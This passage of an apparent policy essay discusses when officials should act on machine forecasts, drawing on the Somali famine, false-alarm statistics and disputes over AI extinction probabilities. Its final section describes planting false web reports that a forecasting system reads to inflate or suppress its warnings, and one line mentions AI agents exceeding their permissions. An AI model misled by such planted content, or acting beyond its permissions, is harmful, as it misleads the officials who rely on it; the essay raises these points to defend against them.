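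In practice, the probability of war needed to justify prevention can be low. *Warning Without Response*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund paper that estimated a return of $26 to $75 on each dollar spent on conflict prevention in countries that had not yet had a conflict. If these figures described only countries where war would otherwise have broken out, the threshold would be between 1.3% and 3.8%. If they are averages that include countries that would have stayed peaceful anyway, they already account for the chance of war, and the threshold is even lower.

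The formula assumes that acting does not make the event more likely. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli leaders received warnings but hesitated to mobilise. According to Ikani, mobilisation would have hurt the economy and might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. An official considering such a step has to compare the chance of war with and without it, and machines have little proven skill at these conditional forecasts.

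### Blame and the Somali famine

Officials may also apply a threshold of their own. Suppose an official expects as much criticism for spending money on a crisis that never comes as for doing nothing before one that does. If she wants only to avoid criticism, she will wait until the probability exceeds 50% before acting. If she expects four times as much criticism for the wasted money, she will wait for 80%. Her threshold would fall to 2% only if she expected 49 times as much criticism for missing a crisis as for a false alarm.

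The 2011 famine in Somalia shows how much harm can follow when warnings don't lead to action. Between August 2010 and the United Nations' declaration of famine on 20 July 2011, two monitoring bodies issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to aid agencies and donors (Bailey, *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, 2012). One of them, the American-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network, specifically warned of famine in March 2011 (FEWS NET, *When early warning is not enough*, 2012). Funding hardly increased until the declaration, then doubled from $309 million to $625 million in the following month. IPS's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017) says that the famine probably killed about 258,000 people, half of them children under five.

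Bailey interviewed 30 people from donors, aid agencies and early-warning bodies. Donor officials feared spending taxpayers' money on a crisis that did not happen, because others could easily trace the decision to them. They recognised the danger of acting too late but gave it much less weight. Inside aid agencies, staff in the affected countries sometimes passed on warnings by email to managers who received more than 100 messages a day, and then felt they had done their part. One interviewee said that without a paper trail it was impossible to tell who had decided anything.

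Disbelief may also have contributed to the delay. ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* lists donors' difficulty with probabilities and the lack of definite statements about how many people would die among the suggested reasons. Politics mattered too, because the Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the famine areas and donors had halved aid over the previous three years to keep it out of the group's hands, according to Bailey's *Managing Famine Risk*. A better forecast would have addressed only the disbelief.

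### False alarms

Acting at a low threshold produces many false alarms. If a system's 8% warnings are well calibrated, about 11 or 12 will be false alarms for each one that comes true. If ten such warnings are independent, the chance that all ten are false alarms is 0.92^10, or about 43%. In that case, an official who prepared each time would have spent 20 million pounds on events that never happened, even though she made the right decision every time.

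Those ten false alarms should lower her trust only slightly. Suppose she began 90% sure that the system's 8% warnings come true 8% of the time, and thought there was a 10% chance that they come true only 1% of the time. After ten false alarms, the probability of the 1% rate rises to about 19%, and her estimate for the next warning falls from 7.3% to 6.7%. She should keep preparing until about 55 warnings in a row have been false alarms. The experiments on visible errors suggest that many people would stop much sooner.

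The evidence that officials discount warnings after earlier false alarms comes mainly from individual cases. Meyer notes that many people remembered critics accusing Britain of overreacting to swine flu in 2009, which turned out milder than expected, and suggests that this led officials to underestimate the coronavirus. Ikani describes how the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeatedly warned their EU colleagues before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but others dismissed them as hawks who had raised false alarms before. In 2022, memories of the American intelligence failure over Iraq made the French and German governments doubt accurate warnings about Ukraine.

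None of these cases isolates the effect of false alarms. British planners had prepared for influenza, which spreads differently from the coronavirus, and several EU countries had economic reasons to disbelieve warnings about Russia. The Iraq example concerns one source's failure on a very different question. Similarly, Dutch civil servants may have rated a teacher-scoring tool lower because of a scandal over childcare benefits.

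Some apparent false alarms are warnings that worked. If a warning of a border closure leads diplomats to settle the underlying dispute, the border stays open and the forecast looks wrong. An office can partly avoid this problem by separating actions that change the event from actions that only limit its damage. Stockpiling medicines, for example, has little effect on whether a neighbour closes its border, so the outcome is still a fair test of the forecast.

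An agency that worries about its reputation may also withhold warnings. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* models an agency, such as the World Health Organization, that must choose between getting a proper response today and preserving its credibility for future events. This conflict is greatest when the agency can only warn or stay silent. If a forecasting system reports every probability, officials can apply their own thresholds, and the supplier has less reason to withhold a low probability, such as 8%.

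In a field experiment with real weather warnings, *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* found that people responded more when the warning came closer to the expected event. If officials behave like the public, they may respond less to forecasts issued months ahead. Describing the likely impacts did not make people in the experiment respond more, although Meyer recommends that experts spell out consequences to decision-makers.

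### Forecasts of AI progress

Governments may increasingly ask machine forecasters about AI itself, a subject on which good forecasters have done badly. The newsletter Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. One failure it lists is their summer 2026 forecast that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are a famous set of mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes.

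A single surprise of that size is weak evidence. Repeated surprises look like much stronger evidence, but AI capabilities tend to advance together, so the surprises may not be independent. Ten independent events that each had a 5% chance would almost never all happen. If the same underlying advance caused all ten, they would happen together 5% of the time. Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that the whole run of errors might therefore amount to one piece of bad luck.

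Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly fails for AI. People who reasoned from a big idea, such as the steady gains from building larger models, may have done better. Telling a forecasting system to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress does not solve the problem. According to the newsletter's sources, the system just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what those views imply.

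A system's good record on elections and oil prices is therefore a poor guide to how much weight its AI forecasts deserve. If the system tends to underestimate AI progress, an official should take its warnings of a sudden advance more seriously than the forecast probability implies, and be more sceptical when it forecasts little change.

She could try to correct for the bias. Suppose a system gives an AI incident a 1% chance, and preparing is worthwhile above 2%. If earlier AI events that the system gave a 1% chance happened 4% of the time, she should prepare. With 100 independent forecasts, there would be only about a 2% chance of four or more such events if the system were accurate. But AI questions are seldom independent, so she would need a longer record. A correction based on 2022 to 2026 would also be too large if progress slowed, and faster progress doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

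### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that policymakers should not use any estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that each fails for these estimates.

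One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate from a trusted theory. This works reasonably well for asteroids, because scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and model the physics of a large one, but no such theory covers technology and governance. Estimates of the risk of extinction by AI therefore rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

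In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another and still gave very different probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100.

| Participants | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The essay argues that forecasters' records on other subjects can't settle who is right, partly because scores barely penalise people who exaggerate tiny risks. In its example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead under a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

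Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of chance variation. If both answered the same questions, all about independent risks below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough with either score. Exaggeration of small risks can therefore be detected in a field with many comparable questions. Extinction doesn't offer many comparable questions, so this part of the argument still holds for the case the essay depends on.

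Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, to act legitimately, a government that restricts people's freedom must give them reasons they could not reasonably reject, and that an unexplained number does not count as a reason. They apply this to restrictions on releasing AI models openly, which would place heavy burdens on particular companies and users. When they republished the essay on Normal Tech in 2026, they stressed that they favour quantitative forecasting in general. Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels on AI.

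The disagreement in the table matters only when the threshold for acting falls between the estimates. If a precaution is worth taking above 2%, for example, the choice of forecaster determines whether to take it. Both medians justify a precaution with a threshold of 0.1%, and none of the figures justifies one with a threshold of 20%. The essay similarly recommends policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

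However, a reader replied under the essay that, given the uncertainty, governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk were high. This is fair, because people who think the probability is unknowable can't treat it as zero or be confident that restrictions would do more harm than good. But the formula breaks down if someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, because the threshold then falls to zero and any precaution seems worthwhile, whatever its drawbacks. The essay compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward justifies belief in God.

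Short-range forecasts avoid much of the objection. An office could forecast whether an AI system will pass a named test of hacking skill within six months, or whether companies will report more than five cases of AI agents exceeding their permissions this year. It could soon check those forecasts against the results. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of such milestones, but warn about how the milestones are defined. When they wrote, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate examinations.

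A good record of predicting such milestones doesn't show whether better hacking skills would lead to a catastrophe. Milestone forecasts are still enough to justify some decisions, such as hiring people to deal with AI incidents.

### Records that officials can check

Suppliers could publish each system's record by subject, separating forecasts about AI from those about elections or wars. Experimental evidence is mixed on whether people would use this information. Smaller stated errors removed aversion in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, but stating the assistant's accuracy made little difference in the age-guessing experiment. Whether or not it affects trust, a record by subject gives an official a reason for how much weight she gives a forecast.

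Offices could also judge systems over many questions, without overreacting to a single miss. The case for this is mainly mathematical. If a system is well calibrated, 50 independent warnings of 8% should be followed by about four events, and by none only 1.5% of the time. Fifty such outcomes would therefore be a useful test, but an office could learn little from the first ten. The office would also need to record its decisions. Without those records, it would be unable, like the aid agencies, to tell bad forecasts from good ones that nobody used.

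### Reasons and adjustments

Written rationales are a riskier remedy. They can point an official to evidence she can check, but in the experiments, fluent explanations often made people accept wrong answers as well as right ones. Meyer thinks the best warnings include options for action. He suggests that Imperial College's coronavirus model was so influential partly because it showed how deaths might develop under different policies. To offer such options, a language-model forecaster would have to predict the effects of decisions, which is where its accuracy is least established. It is safer to ask the system for reasons and sources about the event, and to have people who know the available policies write the options.

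Letting officials adjust a forecast makes them more willing to use it, according to experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, but an adjustment can also cancel a warning. The limit suggested earlier, which lets officials change the odds by a factor of at most 1.5, would prevent this here. An official could lower an 8% forecast only to about 5.5%, still well above the 2% threshold.

### A person who answers for the warning

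Meyer found that the most effective warners tend to have decision-makers' personal trust, a good record, an understanding of their concerns and a similar political outlook. They are also willing to take professional risks. Mukesh Kapila, a senior official, risked his career in 2004 by warning about Darfur on BBC radio. A machine can have a good record, but it has no career to risk, so its warning lacks one of the signs leaders use to judge whether someone is serious.

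A named official could check the forecast, present it, answer for it and make sure it reaches the person who decides. An automatic email may not reach that person. No experiment has tested this approach with machine forecasts of public events. Support for it comes from case studies and from Bailey, who wants organisations to identify who takes each decision and to record the reasons.

Sponsors could also do harm. A sponsor who will be blamed for false alarms may pass on only the warnings she is sure of, which would rule out a forecast of 8%. Her office should therefore judge her on whether she handled the forecast properly, regardless of what happened afterwards. Bailey recommends giving decision-makers "institutional cover" of this kind. Leaders may also trust a sponsor because she shares their politics, which would reintroduce selective adherence.

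### Responses agreed in advance

An office can set its thresholds for action before any warning arrives. Officials might agree to check medicine stocks when the chance of a border closure passes 0.5%, to move supplies at 2% and to evacuate staff at 20%. An 8% forecast would then trigger the first two measures. Officials would not have to defend a new decision under pressure, and they could not lower a threshold unnoticed because a forecast came with a well-written rationale.

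Bailey proposes a similar sequence for famines, starting with steps that nobody would regret if the crisis did not come and releasing more money when conditions reach agreed triggers. Sarah Bressan's *The power and limits of data for peace* (2024), published by the European Union Institute for Security Studies, identifies the lack of mechanisms for sustained preventive action as the weak spot in the EU's system for predicting conflicts. It suggests protocols for acting ahead of a crisis.

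These are recommendations, and neither report measured whether such plans save lives. Bailey expects donor governments to resist arrangements that take funding decisions out of their hands. Agreeing on a response in advance makes action the default, but people can still override it. In a partly comparable case, child protection workers in Allegheny County investigated only about two thirds of the reports that their risk tool marked for mandatory investigation.

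### Wrong and manipulated warnings

All these measures make officials more likely to act on a machine's warnings, including wrong ones. Automatic responses also give outsiders a reason to tamper with the forecast. Someone who knows which websites a system reads could plant false reports of troops at the border, raise its forecast from 1% to 8% and trigger a government response.

With the costs used earlier, a planted alarm of this kind wastes 1 million pounds, because the government spends 2 million to avoid an average loss of 1 million. If planted reports instead lower the forecast from 8% to 1%, the government saves 2 million on preparation but loses 8 million on average, a net loss of 6 million. An office that checks only alarming forecasts for manipulation would miss false reassurance, which is more expensive.

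Governments sometimes want reassuring numbers. Bailey reports that Ethiopia routinely revised down its estimates of how much food aid it needed, and that Niger's president refused to acknowledge his country's food crisis in 2005. An outside forecasting system could make such warnings harder to suppress. But companies that supply forecasts have interests too, particularly when the subject is AI. A government that uses a company's model to forecast how dangerous that company's next model will be should also get a forecast from a source outside the company.

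The calculation changes for actions that are hard to reverse or could provoke the forecast event, such as mobilising troops. A mistaken mobilisation could cost far more than 2 million pounds, so no forecast should trigger one automatically. A person needs time to examine the evidence, which may include planted reports. A second forecasting system may not help if it reads the same reports, so confirmation should come from a source that the people who planted them could not influence, such as embassy staff who can drive to the border and look.
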